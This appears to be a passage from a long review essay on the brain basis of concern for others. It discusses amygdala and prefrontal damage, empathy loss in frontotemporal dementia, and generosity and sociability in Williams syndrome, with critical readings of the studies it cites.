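Adults with early prefrontal damage resemble people with psychopathy in their disregard for rules and lack of remorse, and Taber-Thomas and colleagues found similar selfish judgements in both. But the two Iowa adults were aggressive on impulse rather than in pursuit of a goal, and their attempts to hide what they had done were almost childlike. According to Daniel Tranel, the study's senior author, the brain of a person with psychopathy typically looks entirely normal on a clinical scan.

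The likeness still matters for the dispute over psychopathy. Byrnes thinks that some people are born without the usual social motivation. If he is also right that the prefrontal cortex is part of the brain's learning system, damage to that system can produce similar behaviour without affecting the inborn drives. So callous behaviour from early childhood isn't enough to show that a drive is missing. These two patients had the caring homes that a fair test requires, but they didn't learn normally from their own rewards and punishments, so their cases don't show which account is right either.

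### The amygdala and generosity

Byrnes places some of the learning circuits behind social feelings in the amygdala. Urbach–Wiethe disease, an inherited condition that can calcify the amygdala on both sides of the brain, gives researchers a rare chance to study what happens without it. In some patients, the disease damages only the basolateral part, which receives detailed information from the cortex and learns which things signal reward or danger.

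According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, people with damage to both amygdalas rate strangers as more trustworthy and approachable than other people do, apparently because they can't use signs of threat in a person's eyes. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes patients with amygdala damage from Urbach–Wiethe disease as profoundly impaired in learning from social information.

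As with the prefrontal cortex, the age at which the amygdala is damaged may matter. A woman known as SM, whose amygdalas were damaged very early, can't recognise fear in faces, while people whose amygdalas are damaged later often can. Some researchers infer that the amygdala is needed to learn to recognise fear in faces, but not to recognise it afterwards.

Yet SM is unusually generous. She once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger, although she was poor, and she walked several miles through a severe thunderstorm to comfort a friend. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) cites her case as a reason not to assume that amygdala damage makes people callous. Her fearlessness may have made it easier to approach a stranger or walk through a storm, but giving away the coat was still a sacrifice.

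They also gave 21 patients with damage to one amygdala the photograph task from their vmPFC study. The patients chose to focus on the child's feelings 43% of the time, compared with 39% for people with other brain damage and 52% for healthy people, but the differences weren't significant. Unlike the other groups, the patients found sharing the child's feelings no more unpleasant than describing the child. However, the remaining amygdala may have been enough for the task, and the task didn't test whether patients would help the child.

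A recent experiment measured generosity directly in people with Urbach–Wiethe disease whose damage was limited to the basolateral amygdala on both sides. It looked at *social discounting*, the tendency to give less to people who are less close. Researchers often describe this as

value = A / (1 + kN)

where A is the value of a benefit to the closest possible person, N is the recipient's place on a list running from closest to most distant, and k measures how steeply generosity falls. If k is 0.02, a benefit to the fiftieth person on the list is worth half of A. If k is 0.06, it is worth a quarter, while a benefit to the first person is hardly affected.

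Two published summaries of this experiment disagree. *The Amygdala and Politics* reports that the patients were less generous than healthy people and that their generosity fell more steeply the less close they were to the recipient. Scheffer and colleagues describe the patients as less discerning about whom to help, which suggests that closeness mattered less to them. The first summary is more specific, and if it is right, the basolateral amygdala helps extend generosity beyond friends and family. SM's generosity towards strangers doesn't contradict this, because her damage extends beyond the basolateral amygdala.

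### Learning from other people's rewards, or feeling them

No single loss easily explains both the effort experiment and the learning experiment. Poor learning can't explain the effort result, because the patients could see what the stranger would gain. If the stranger's gains had only become less rewarding, the patients should have learned as well for the stranger as for no one. The vmPFC therefore probably contributes both to valuing other people's gains and to learning from them. The patients also lost their advantage in playing for themselves, which suggests that the vmPFC has a similar role in a person's own rewards. Only the subgenual finding suggests that part of the learning system deals mainly with other people.

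Such a specialised part might still not produce the reward itself. On the dedicated-drive account, an inborn circuit deeper in the brain would supply the reward, and the cingulate would use it to learn which acts help. On the general-learning account, the cingulate would handle whatever value a person had learned to place on other people's gains. The childhood cases also show that any inborn drive isn't enough by itself. The two Iowa adults had no visible damage to the deep regions where Byrnes places such drives, yet neither developed dependable concern for others.

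A more direct test would measure patients' immediate reaction to a stranger's win separately from what they learn from it. Researchers could tell patients that a stranger had just won money and record the patients' facial expressions and striatal activity, without asking them to choose anything. If patients responded normally but then learned poorly, that would mean the injury had spared the source of the reward. If they responded normally to their own winnings but not at all to the stranger's, the injury would have removed the reward of seeing a stranger win, though that reward could have been either inborn or learned.

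## What is lost when frontotemporal dementia takes away empathy?

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) is one of a group of diseases that shrink the frontal and temporal lobes. It destroys brain tissue over years, whereas a stroke or a tumour operation does so once. Some diseases in the group begin with trouble finding or understanding words, but bvFTD begins with a change of character, and concern for others is one of the first things to decline.

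According to *Case report*, an article on criminal responsibility in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), frontotemporal disease starts at about 58 on average, earlier than Alzheimer's disease, though it can start anywhere from 35 to 80. The signs of bvFTD include uninhibited behaviour, apathy, loss of sympathy or empathy, repetitive or compulsive habits, and changes in eating. Memory and sense of direction remain fairly intact.

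Loss of empathy helps doctors diagnose frontotemporal dementia, so researchers are almost certain to find less empathy in patients than in healthy people. It is more useful to know which parts of concern for others patients have lost, and whether another symptom explains the change.

### Why the anatomy can't settle the dispute

*Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Hua, Sible and colleagues, 2018) reports that the disease selectively damages the *salience network*, which helps people generate emotions and sense the state of their own bodies. Two parts of this network, the front of the insula and the anterior cingulate, shrink early. The other parts are the amygdala, the ventral (lower) striatum, the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex.

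Byrnes divides the brain into a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a learning part, which includes most of the rest of this network. A patient who stops caring may therefore have lost a drive, the values learned from it, or the connections between them. The disease also disturbs rewards unrelated to other people. For example, many patients develop a craving for sweets or alcohol.

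Scans of patients don't narrow this down much. Hua and colleagues found shrinkage in regions including the insula, cingulate, striatum and amygdala. They didn't single out the hypothalamus, but they had blurred the scans by 8 millimetres, as is usual in this kind of analysis, which makes such a small structure easy to miss.

The side of the brain affected by the disease seems to matter. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders* (Gainotti, 2019) reviewed 26 studies bearing on whether the right hemisphere dominates emotion, and 25 supported the idea. In one of them, socially undesirable behaviour was an early symptom in 11 of 12 patients with mainly right-sided disease, but in only 2 of 19 with mainly left-sided disease. Timing may explain part of this difference, because left-sided damage affects language, so those patients may see a doctor before their behaviour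 changes.

### Giving money away when it costs nothing

Relatives' complaints about coldness are hard to compare, so researchers have tried to measure generosity directly. *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy* (Sturm, Perry and colleagues, 2017) adapted an experiment in which a monkey chooses between a token that brings food only to itself and one that also feeds its neighbour. The study tested 20 people with bvFTD, 15 with Alzheimer's disease and 39 healthy people.

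Each participant sat beside the experimenter and made 36 choices between two cards, playing for quarters. On nine trials, the participant could give the experimenter money without losing any. On another nine, giving reduced the participant's winnings. On the remaining 18, one card was plainly better for the participant, to check that they understood the task.

| Group | Generous choices when giving was free | Generous choices when giving was costly | Better card chosen when it paid both players more |
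|---|---|---|---|
| bvFTD | 70% | 25% | 93% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 76% | 31% | 95% |
| Healthy people | 88% | 20% | 100% |

When giving was free, the bvFTD patients gave less than healthy people did, an average of $2.71 of a possible $3.75 compared with $3.05. The Alzheimer's group fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either, so the change may not be specific to bvFTD.

Sturm and colleagues call these free gifts "prosocial giving", but only the costly trials tested prosocial motivation. On those trials, patients gave as much as healthy people. This is weak evidence that their willingness to make sacrifices had survived, because healthy people made the generous choice only a fifth of the time, which left little room for patients to do worse, and the recipient was a researcher at work rather than someone in need.

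In the free trials, someone who didn't care at all whether the experimenter won money would choose at random and be generous about half the time. The patients were generous 70% of the time, roughly midway between indifference and the healthy average.

Carelessness explains only part of the gap. The patients missed the better card on 7% of the trials where it paid both players more. Since a guess is wrong half the time, they may have been guessing on about 14% of trials. Guessing that often would lower a healthy person's free generosity from 88% to about 83%, not to 70%. The patients also didn't doubt that the experimenter would be paid. Those who were asked were more confident of it than the healthy people who were asked.

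The experimenter's presence makes the motive harder to identify, because healthy people had just chatted with the person beside them and may have wanted to seem kind. In Byrnes's terms, the patients may have lost Approval Reward and kept some Sympathy Reward. Sturm and colleagues note that people with bvFTD show strikingly little embarrassment, which would fit a loss of interest in approval. An anonymous version of the game could test this.

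Generosity in the game was also unrelated to relatives' ratings of how much concern participants showed in daily life. Either generosity with a few quarters is a poor measure of concern, or the game and the ratings measure different things.

### More giving with a smaller striatum

Sturm and colleagues compared free giving with brain scans from most of the participants, adjusting for diagnosis and severity. People gave less if they had a smaller right pulvinar, a part of the thalamus strongly connected to the insula and cingulate. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it in a smaller group when the analysis also adjusted for how confident people were that the experimenter would be paid.

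The other, unexpected result was that people with more shrinkage in the left ventral striatum gave more. This region responds to money, food, smiling faces and the sight of someone else winning. If giving depended on sharing the winner's pleasure through this region, losing tissue there should have made people less generous.

Sturm and colleagues suggest that right-sided damage mainly changes the response to things like food, while left-sided damage loosens the control of positive feelings and makes some people warmer. They cite an earlier report of excessive generosity after damage to the left ventral striatum.

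A simpler possibility, which the study didn't test, is that the patients no longer enjoy finishing ahead of others. People who enjoy that have a reason to withhold a gift even when giving it is free, and a patient who had lost that pleasure would have one less reason to refuse. Either way, a patient's generous choice doesn't show that the capacity for concern is intact, because the disease may have removed a competing motive instead.

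### Less sorrow for the victim, but as much discomfort

The Giving Game measured people's choices but didn't ask what they felt. In *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia*, Baez, Manes and colleagues (2014) did ask, and tried to find out which part of empathy fails independently of the others. They showed short animations to 37 patients with early bvFTD, four of whom couldn't do the task, and to 30 healthy people. In 11 animations one person hurt another on purpose, for example by stepping on a toe. In 11 more the harm was accidental, and in three nobody was hurt. The faces were hidden, so viewers had to rely on posture and movement.

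After each animation, participants used a sliding scale to rate how sad they felt for the victim, how upset they were by what had happened, how bad the other person's intentions were, and how much punishment was due. Healthy people felt sadder for victims of deliberate harm than for victims of accidents. The patients did not, and they felt less sad than healthy people for victims of deliberate harm. But they reported as much discomfort as healthy people at what they saw.

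The patients also misjudged intentions. They had trouble recognising accidents, saw malice where there was none, and thought harmless acts deserved more punishment. These differences disappeared once the analysis allowed for scores on tests of planning, working memory and self-control. The lack of sadness remained, even after a separate adjustment for how well people recognised emotions, read other minds and knew social norms. It was also no greater in patients with poorer general mental ability. Baez and colleagues conclude that loss of concern is a primary symptom, and that the mistakes about intentions follow from other problems.

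If that is right, these patients still react to an injury but no longer value the victim's welfare, a combination that Millidge's theory allows for. But bvFTD also damages the amygdala, which he thinks wincing mainly depends on. The dedicated-drive account can explain the combination equally well, as a loss of Sympathy Reward that leaves ordinary alarm intact.

The evidence for the combination is weaker than it looks. "How upset do you feel for what happened?" could be about the viewer's own unease or about the victim, and patients may not have understood it as the researchers intended. Statistical adjustment can account only for what the tests measure. The paper describes the groups as matched but lists average ages of 66 and 55, so they may also have differed in age.

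Relatives' ratings give less reason to think that concern fails first. Foster, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Examining empathy deficits across familial forms of frontotemporal dementia*, collected ratings of 676 members of families with inherited forms of the disease. On scales from 7 to 35, people who had developed bvFTD averaged 19.5 for concern and 14.4 for taking another person's point of view, compared with 27.6 and 25.4 for family members without the mutation. Relative to the normal spread of scores, perspective-taking had fallen further than concern.

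### Could another symptom explain the coldness?

Patients who can't recognise distress can't respond to it, however much they might care. Hua and colleagues showed ten photographs of a man's face to 26 people with bvFTD and 25 healthy people. The patients identified sadness 40% of the time, compared with 68% for the healthy people, and disgust 36%, compared with 92%. Poor recognition must explain some of their unresponsiveness at home. It can't easily explain the results of the Giving Game, where there was no emotion to recognise and the instructions stated exactly what each card would pay.

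A general flattening of emotion doesn't fit the evidence either. Hua and colleagues attached electrodes to the cheek muscle used to smile and the brow muscle used to frown. The patients' smiling muscle reacted more strongly than other people's to happy and proud faces, and also to neutral, surprised and disgusted ones. Their frowning muscle reacted normally. Before the task, they had also reported more positive feelings than healthy people did.

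Compassion and love/tenderness were two of the four positive feelings on that list. The researchers reported only a combined score, so the patients may have been mostly amused. Still, people who are losing concern for others evidently don't always describe themselves as cold. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, a review of such symptoms, notes that patients tend to overestimate their own empathy, which is a reason for caution about the self-ratings Baez and colleagues used.

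Hua and colleagues propose that excessive positive emotion undermines empathy, because someone who is always cheerful doesn't adjust to another person's mood. Relatives did rate people with stronger smiling reactions as less empathetic, and the correlation was extremely strong (−0.94). But it pooled seven patients with nine healthy people. Patients smile more and have lower ratings, so combining the groups would produce a correlation even if smiling had no effect on empathy. Individual reactions varied enormously, so a few patients probably account for much of the difference in smiling. When the man in the photograph looked sad, the patients' smiling muscle reacted no more than the healthy people's.

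Apathy is harder to rule out, because someone who has stopped doing much of anything will also stop helping. Gainotti describes a study that linked apathy to shrinkage across much of the frontal lobes and in part of the right striatum, and disinhibition to shrinkage in a smaller set of frontal areas and the insula. The affected regions overlap, and many patients have both symptoms.

People can become less helpful without caring less about others, as Parkinson's disease shows. In this disease, the brain loses cells that make dopamine. *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease* found that patients were more willing to work for other people's benefit when they had taken their dopamine medication than when they hadn't. A lack of dopamine can therefore make someone less helpful, and medication can reverse the change.

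The Giving Game avoids this problem too, because choosing the generous card took no more effort than choosing the other. It also counts against disinhibition, because people who couldn't resist a reward should have kept more for themselves when giving was costly. The patients didn't, although a quarter isn't very tempting. So patients do seem to lose interest in other people's gains in a way that these other symptoms don't explain, but the direct evidence is only a modest difference in gifts that cost the giver little.

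A handle-squeezing test like the one Lockwood and colleagues used would better distinguish apathy from a loss of concern. Apathy should make patients work less for both themselves and a stranger, while a loss of concern should make them work less only for the stranger.

### Do patients still know right from wrong?

According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, about half of people with frontotemporal dementia behave in sociopathic ways, breaking social rules they learned long ago. Some commit crimes. Doctors often say that such patients know the rules but no longer care, and there is evidence for this. *Case report* notes that patients may understand what they are doing and occasionally admit that it was wrong. In an interview study of 16 patients, all could describe the likely consequences of their behaviour, but 12 said they weren't "very concerned" about them.

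Experiments with moral questions give similar results. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included people with bvFTD. In one, 26 people with frontotemporal dementia knew moral norms as well as 26 people with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people did. They differed only when a dilemma called for a quick emotional judgement. In another, ten people with bvFTD were more willing than others to harm someone directly for the greater good, and showed less bodily arousal while considering it.

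In a third study, the 26 patients resolved moral dilemmas much as other people did, but 61.5% of them felt "extremely good" about their decision after the most difficult ones. Most people find such decisions painful whatever they choose.

However, when researchers test patients' knowledge of social norms more thoroughly, they find that it is damaged too. In *Impairments in knowledge of social norms* (de Boer, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024), 34 people with bvFTD answered 22 yes-or-no questions about what is socially acceptable, such as whether one may spit on the floor. They averaged 15 correct answers, compared with 19 for healthy people.

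But they hadn't simply forgotten what is forbidden. They approved of unacceptable behaviour about twice out of 12 chances, not significantly more often than healthy people did. Most of their errors came from being too strict, such as saying that nobody should wear the same shirt twice in two weeks. They made 5.1 such errors out of a possible ten, compared with 2.1 for healthy people. Many patients answered "no" to nearly everything, and someone who always did so would get 12 questions right without knowing any of the norms. So the questionnaire may partly measure a habit of saying no. Baez and colleagues used a similar questionnaire and found no significant difference between patients and healthy people.

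Knowing a rule is also different from knowing the consequences of breaking it. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* (Zahn, Green and colleagues, 2017) tested whether 19 patients could pick the more likely of two consequences of an act. For example, someone who ignores an employer's requests is more likely to end up with a lower standard of living than to suffer a violent attack. For long-term consequences, the patients chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 87% for healthy people, and about half the patients scored below the normal range.

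Many of these patients also had trouble with the meanings of words, which would lower their scores on any written test. Better evidence comes from five who did disproportionately worse on long-term consequences than on short-term ones, though in one case the long-term answers may just have seemed less likely. Zahn and colleagues argue that such patients act on impulse because they no longer know what the consequences will be, not because they lack self-control.

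That can't be the whole explanation for bad conduct after brain damage. EVR, the patient who lost his savings after surgery, did well on an earlier test of social consequences, although that test may have relied more on short-term ones. A person can also know exactly what will happen to a victim and not mind. But Zahn and colleagues' findings undermine the idea that bvFTD removes concern and leaves moral understanding untouched. Capitani and colleagues describe another failure of understanding. Patients tend to judge by results, so they blame people too much for accidents and too little for failed attempts to do harm.

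Patients sometimes explain their choices in surprisingly kind terms. In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed patients about dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. According to Capitani and colleagues' summary, the seven patients reasoned less precisely than seven healthy people, but appealed mainly to kindness, altruism and obeying rules. We can't tell from interviews whether the patients still wanted to help others or had kept only the words for it.

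The larger literature also provides little evidence about how patients behave. Capitani and colleagues excluded experiments on cheating, so their review covers what patients judge to be right, not whether they do it.

Both accounts of concern can explain why someone might remember the rules but stop caring. Remembering what is allowed doesn't require a reward, but staying motivated does. That reward may have come from an inborn circuit that the disease has damaged (the dedicated-drive account) or from learned values that it has erased (the general-learning account).

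### Do old attachments fade as fast as concern for strangers?

The order in which concern disappears could be more revealing, because the two accounts predict different orders. If the disease removed only the inborn drive and left learning intact, concern for the closest people would fade first, because patients help them most often. At the learning rate in the earlier examples, helping would lose most of its value after 20 unrewarded occasions. A man who does five small things a day for his wife would reach that point in four days. With a friend he helps once a month, it would take 20 months.

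On the general-learning account, a patient's concern for his devoted wife should outlast his concern for strangers, because she would keep rewarding his kindness with meals, comfort and company. If the disease destroyed the stored values themselves, there would be no simple prediction, though the most practised values might survive longest, as old memories often do in other dementias.

These figures are only an illustration. Strong attachments may change more slowly than newer ones, and bvFTD also damages learning. But the figures show why it would be useful to know whom patients stop caring about first.

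Families report that patients before long lose empathy for everyone, including the people closest to them. Hua and colleagues write that this loss wears away even long-standing relationships, and Foster and colleagues describe it as arguably one of the most distressing symptoms for relatives. Neither group compared the loss of old attachments with the loss of concern for strangers. The usual questionnaire asks, for instance, whether the patient feels protective when someone is being taken advantage of, but doesn't specify who, so a wife who fills it in may be thinking of how her husband treats her. The Giving Game didn't allow the comparison either, because its only recipient was someone the participants had just met.

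In roughly 20–30% of cases, a single mutation causes frontotemporal dementia, and each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. Researchers can therefore follow carriers who are still well but will probably become ill, and observe the loss of empathy as it develops.

Carriers seem to have normal concern for most of their lives. In Foster and colleagues' study, the 256 carriers without symptoms had average concern ratings of 26.3 to 27.3, depending on the gene, compared with 27.6 for relatives without a mutation. De Boer and colleagues found that carriers without symptoms knew social norms as well as healthy people did. The mutations therefore don't prevent concern or knowledge of social norms from developing, so bvFTD shows the effects of losing these abilities in adulthood rather than of never developing them.

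Foster and colleagues found that concern was close to normal in people at the mildest stage of the disease but scored only 20 or 21 in people with full symptoms. The study compared different people at a single time, so it can't show whether concern collapses suddenly as the disease progresses. The researchers also defined the stages partly by behaviour. Someone who had begun to treat others coldly would be more likely to count as fully ill, which exaggerates the difference between the stages.

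In *Longitudinal variability in resting heart rate associates with empathy decline*, Rhodes, Massimo and colleagues (2025) spent up to seven years following 348 mutation carriers without symptoms, 202 carriers with symptoms and 311 relatives without a mutation. Concern declined more in people whose resting heart rate rose, and among carriers this link was stronger once symptoms had begun.

The link also appeared in healthy relatives without a mutation, so it doesn't necessarily reflect damage to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which help to control the heart and are where Byrnes places inborn drives. Rhodes and colleagues think it reflects a general effect of the body's state on empathy. A rising heart rate didn't predict which carriers would become ill.

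Apathy may be an earlier warning. Malpetti, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Apathy in presymptomatic genetic frontotemporal dementia predicts cognitive decline* that mutation carriers who were apathetic before other symptoms appeared later declined more in their thinking. If apathy often comes first, some of the earliest coldness that families notice may be a general loss of motivation.

The same families could help test directly whether carriers first lose concern for strangers or for the people closest to them. Each year, researchers could ask carriers how much money or effort they would give up for a spouse, a friend, an acquaintance and a stranger. If concern for strangers faded first, social discounting, the drop in generosity as social distance grows, would become steeper. If concern for the closest people faded first, carriers would soon give up less for a spouse, but discounting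 would stay level or become shallower. At each visit, carriers would also need to work for their own rewards, so that researchers could tell a loss of concern for others from growing apathy.

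## Does the strong sociability of Williams syndrome make people more generous?

Williams syndrome is present from birth and makes people unusually eager for company, whereas brain damage and dementia take concern for others away from people who once had it. The syndrome occurs when 26 to 28 genes are missing from one copy of chromosome 7. About one baby in 7,500 has it, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*.

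The eagerness appears in infancy and lasts into adulthood. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* adds that people with the syndrome rate unfamiliar faces as more approachable than others their age do, and more often choose to approach faces that look untrustworthy.

If concern for others grew out of enjoying their company, people with Williams syndrome should be unusually generous as well as sociable. Parents do describe them as very empathetic and good at showing concern, but such descriptions are weak evidence of generosity. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (Foti, Costanzo and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test sharing or fairness in people with the syndrome.

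### Drawn to people but short of friends

Most people with Williams syndrome have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. Their IQs average between 50 and 60 and range from about 40 to 100. They usually speak much better than they draw or find their way around.

People with Williams syndrome make few friends despite their friendliness. Järvinen and Bellugi (2013), in *What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?*, note that people with the syndrome are keen to start conversations but lack the skill to keep them going. Chen and colleagues suggest other reasons children's friendships fail, such as standing too close, preferring to play alone and having few interests in common with their classmates. *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* describes the children's social contact as often indiscriminate, with little awareness that strangers can be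 dangerous.

People with Williams syndrome are often anxious, though typically about things other than people. In *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome*, Kleberg, Willfors and colleagues (2023) found that 15 of the 22 people they assessed had a current anxiety disorder.

People with Williams syndrome have an uneven understanding of other minds. They do well at matching faces that show the same emotion, but most studies find that they struggle with false-belief tasks. In a typical task, someone leaves the room, a toy is moved from one box to another, and the child has to say where the person will look for it on returning. A 2026 review, *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome*, also warns against treating everyone with the syndrome as alike, because some have communication difficulties that overlap with those of autism.

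### Sharing sweets with someone who isn't there

Foti and colleagues tested 17 people with Williams syndrome in Rome, aged 8 to 41, and 20 children without it. The children were about six years old, which was also the average mental age of the people with the syndrome.

Each participant received six sweets, a red box for sweets to keep and a blue box for sweets to give to someone else. The recipient was absent, and the experimenter promised to see that person later. The experimenter then turned round so that nobody could watch the participant decide.

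This first trial is the study's best test of prosocial motivation, because participants who gave had fewer sweets for themselves and got no company or thanks in return. The researchers expected the people with Williams syndrome to give more than the children, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

Next, an adult sat beside the participant and played the game herself, once selfishly, giving away one of six sweets, and once generously, giving away five. After each demonstration she turned away, and the participant divided six more sweets with a new recipient. Half of the results in the table below compare the two groups, and the rest compare each group with its own first trial. The percentages, calculated from the published test statistics, are the chance that a randomly chosen person with the syndrome gave more than a randomly chosen child, counting ties as half.

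| Trial | Chance that the person with the syndrome gave more | p-value for the difference between groups | Syndrome group compared with its first trial | Children compared with their first trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 56% | 0.50 | – | – |
| After the selfish adult | 69% | 0.046 | Gave more | Gave less |
| After the generous adult | 66% | 0.093 | Gave more | Gave less |

The first trial had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference in generosity, but it showed no sign of the large one we might expect given how eager people with Williams syndrome are for company. Foti and colleagues point out that autistic people, who tend to be less drawn to company, also share about as much as others of similar IQ. People may learn how much it is usual to give, regardless of how much they like company.

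### Was the increase generosity or imitation?

The people with Williams syndrome gave more sweets after watching the selfish adult give one than they had at first, so they weren't copying her exactly. Most didn't copy the generous adult exactly either. After watching her, five of the 17 gave away more than half their sweets, compared with two on the first trial. Among the 20 children, the number rose from none to two.

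Foti and colleagues think that people with the syndrome may have seen even the gift of a single sweet as kind, and responded by being nicer than usual. Or they may have enjoyed sitting beside the adult so much that they felt like giving. In either case, company seems to have prompted the extra generosity, since the recipients were still absent but a friendly adult had just given something away.

Participants might also have given more later because they had got used to the game, as the trial without a demonstration always came first. The children had the same practice and gave less, but practice may affect a six-year-old differently from an adult with an intellectual disability. The adults had also been told to share for many more years and perhaps had less appetite for sweets, although the older adults gave no more than the younger ones.

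The statistics also have a problem. To test whether giving changed between trials, the researchers used a Friedman test, which ranks each person's three trials and measures how well the rankings agree across people. The highest possible result, when everyone's rankings match, is 34 for 17 people and 40 for 20, but the paper reports 77.64 and 90.79. Until someone reanalyses the data, the evidence that giving rose in one group and fell in the other is doubtful. The comparisons between groups used a different test and don't have this problem, but only one of the three was significant, and only just.

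### Giving up a sweet so that a puppet gets none

The second experiment gave 14 people with Williams syndrome and 17 children a chance to be generous with almost no effort. Each sat opposite a puppet, with sweets laid out on two trays. Pulling a green handle delivered the sweets to both players, while pulling a red one tipped them all into a bowl that neither could take from.

On some trials the participant would get one sweet and the puppet four. The researchers expected people with Williams syndrome to accept, since accepting would get them a sweet and be kind to the puppet. Instead, both groups refused these offers more often than offers of one sweet each, and the odds of refusal were about 1.7 times as high. They were willing to lose a sweet to stop the puppet getting more than they did.

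Both groups mostly accepted offers that gave them four sweets and the puppet one. They were more likely to reject equal offers in that session, perhaps because one sweet was disappointing after four. Neither group gave up its advantage to be fair, which children in several countries start to do at about age eight to ten.

A puppet's welfare may not matter much to anyone, so the game can't show how people with Williams syndrome would treat a real person. It does show that a strong liking for people doesn't prevent envy. The participants disliked having less than a partner but didn't seem to mind having more, in the terms Krajbich and colleagues used for patients with vmPFC damage.

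### More comforting, but not more help

The results look different when the other person is in the room. Foti and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Plesa Skwerer and Tager-Flusberg, in which an experimenter pretended to have hurt her knee. Young children with Williams syndrome comforted her more than typically developing children or children with Down syndrome did.

The same children were not more helpful in general. When the experimenter spilled beads on the floor, children in all groups helped without being asked. When she asked for help folding a toy tunnel, those with Williams syndrome helped less than the typically developing children. Folding a tunnel takes spatial skills that the syndrome impairs, so helping less doesn't mean they were less willing.

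Comforting someone is a poor test of willingness to make a sacrifice, because the child gives up little and gets close contact with an adult. A child who wanted only the contact would behave much like one who wanted the pain to stop. But the children in this study could see a person in distress, unlike those in the game with sweets. Byrnes's proposed drive depends on inborn detectors of faces and voices, so an unusually strong version of it might also appear with a hurt experimenter but not with an absent stranger.

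Researchers could separate these explanations by letting participants watch someone in difficulty through a one-way window and give up sweets to help, with no chance of meeting that person afterwards. A participant who mainly wanted company would then have no extra reason to give.

### Learning from smiles and coins

Kleberg and colleagues asked whether people with Williams syndrome find friendly faces especially rewarding. They tested 25 people with the syndrome, 24 with intellectual disabilities from other genetic conditions and 56 without a disability. Most took part online at home.

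Participants chose between two balloons 75 times in each of two rounds. One balloon won on two-thirds of trials and the other on one-third. A win brought an animation of a smiling woman in one round and a pile of gold coins in the other. Losses looked the same in both rounds.

With smiles, the people with Williams syndrome chose the better balloon 63% of the time, compared with 59% with coins. That is only about three more correct choices in 75, but neither of the other groups did significantly better with smiles. Those with other disabilities scored 62% with smiles and 61% with coins, and those without a disability scored 66% and 68%.

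To find out what had changed, the researchers fitted a learning model with three numbers for each person. The learning rate α works as it does in the basic update rule. The number β measures how reliably someone picks the balloon they currently value more, so a high β means less random choices (in the study of learning after vmPFC damage, it meant more random ones). The third number, d, sets how much losses matter compared with wins:

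r = 1 − d after a win, and r = −d after a loss

A win is worth 0.5 and a loss −0.5 when d is 0.5, but only 0.2 and −0.8 when d is 0.8. The better balloon wins two-thirds of the time, so at d = 0.8 its average value is about −0.13, and even a good choice feels bad overall.

In the Williams group, d was well above 0.5 in both rounds and higher than in people without a disability. Smiles lowered d but didn't significantly change α or β. Kleberg and colleagues conclude that people with the syndrome usually learn to avoid losing more than to win, and that smiles partly correct this by making wins count for more.

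The number d may also reflect how often people switch balloons. The model also updates the value of the balloon the person didn't choose, using 1 − r in place of r. If d is 0.8, a win therefore moves the chosen balloon's value towards 0.2 and the other's towards 0.8, so the person tends to switch even after winning. The Williams group did switch often, repeating their previous choice only 34% of the time with coins and 45% with smiles. Smiles may have made winning feel better, or they may just have held people's attention so that they switched less.

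The smile was for the participant, and nobody else gained anything when the participant won. The experiment is evidence that a friendly face is a stronger reward for people with the syndrome. This reward is closer to Byrnes's Approval Reward, the pleasure of being liked, than to his Sympathy Reward.

### One gene that makes mice work for company

Some people lack only part of the stretch of DNA usually missing in Williams syndrome, and comparing them with others helps to show which genes affect sociability. One such patient led researchers to suspect that sociability is affected by *GTF2I*, a gene that controls the activity of many other genes. Experiments with two lines of mice, each missing about half of the stretch, supported this. Losing the half that contains the mouse version of *GTF2I* made mice more interested in other mice, while losing the other half mainly impaired their learning.

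Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017), in *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, measured how hard mice would work for company. Pressing a lever opened a door for 15 seconds, letting the mouse meet another through a wire grid. Each visit required three more presses than the last. On average, 14 mice missing one copy of *Gtf2i* were still pressing when a visit required 47 presses, while 14 normal siblings gave up at about 24.

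When a second lever offered sweetened milk, both groups preferred the milk. The mice missing a copy of the gene pressed an average of 136 times for company and 198 times for milk, while their siblings pressed 113 and 330 times. The groups differed mostly because the mice missing a copy were less interested in milk, so they weren't more eager for every kind of reward. An extra copy of the gene didn't make mice less sociable, so sociability doesn't rise steadily as the number of copies falls.

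How the gene affects sociability is still unclear. *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements* (2025) links it to myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres. Removing the gene from one class of neurons in the front of the mouse brain disrupted myelin and made the mice more sociable. Chen and colleagues report that clemastine and 4-aminopyridine, two drugs that improve signalling along these fibres, partly reversed the behavioural changes. The cause looks more like a change in how well many circuits communicate than damage to a single circuit for liking others.

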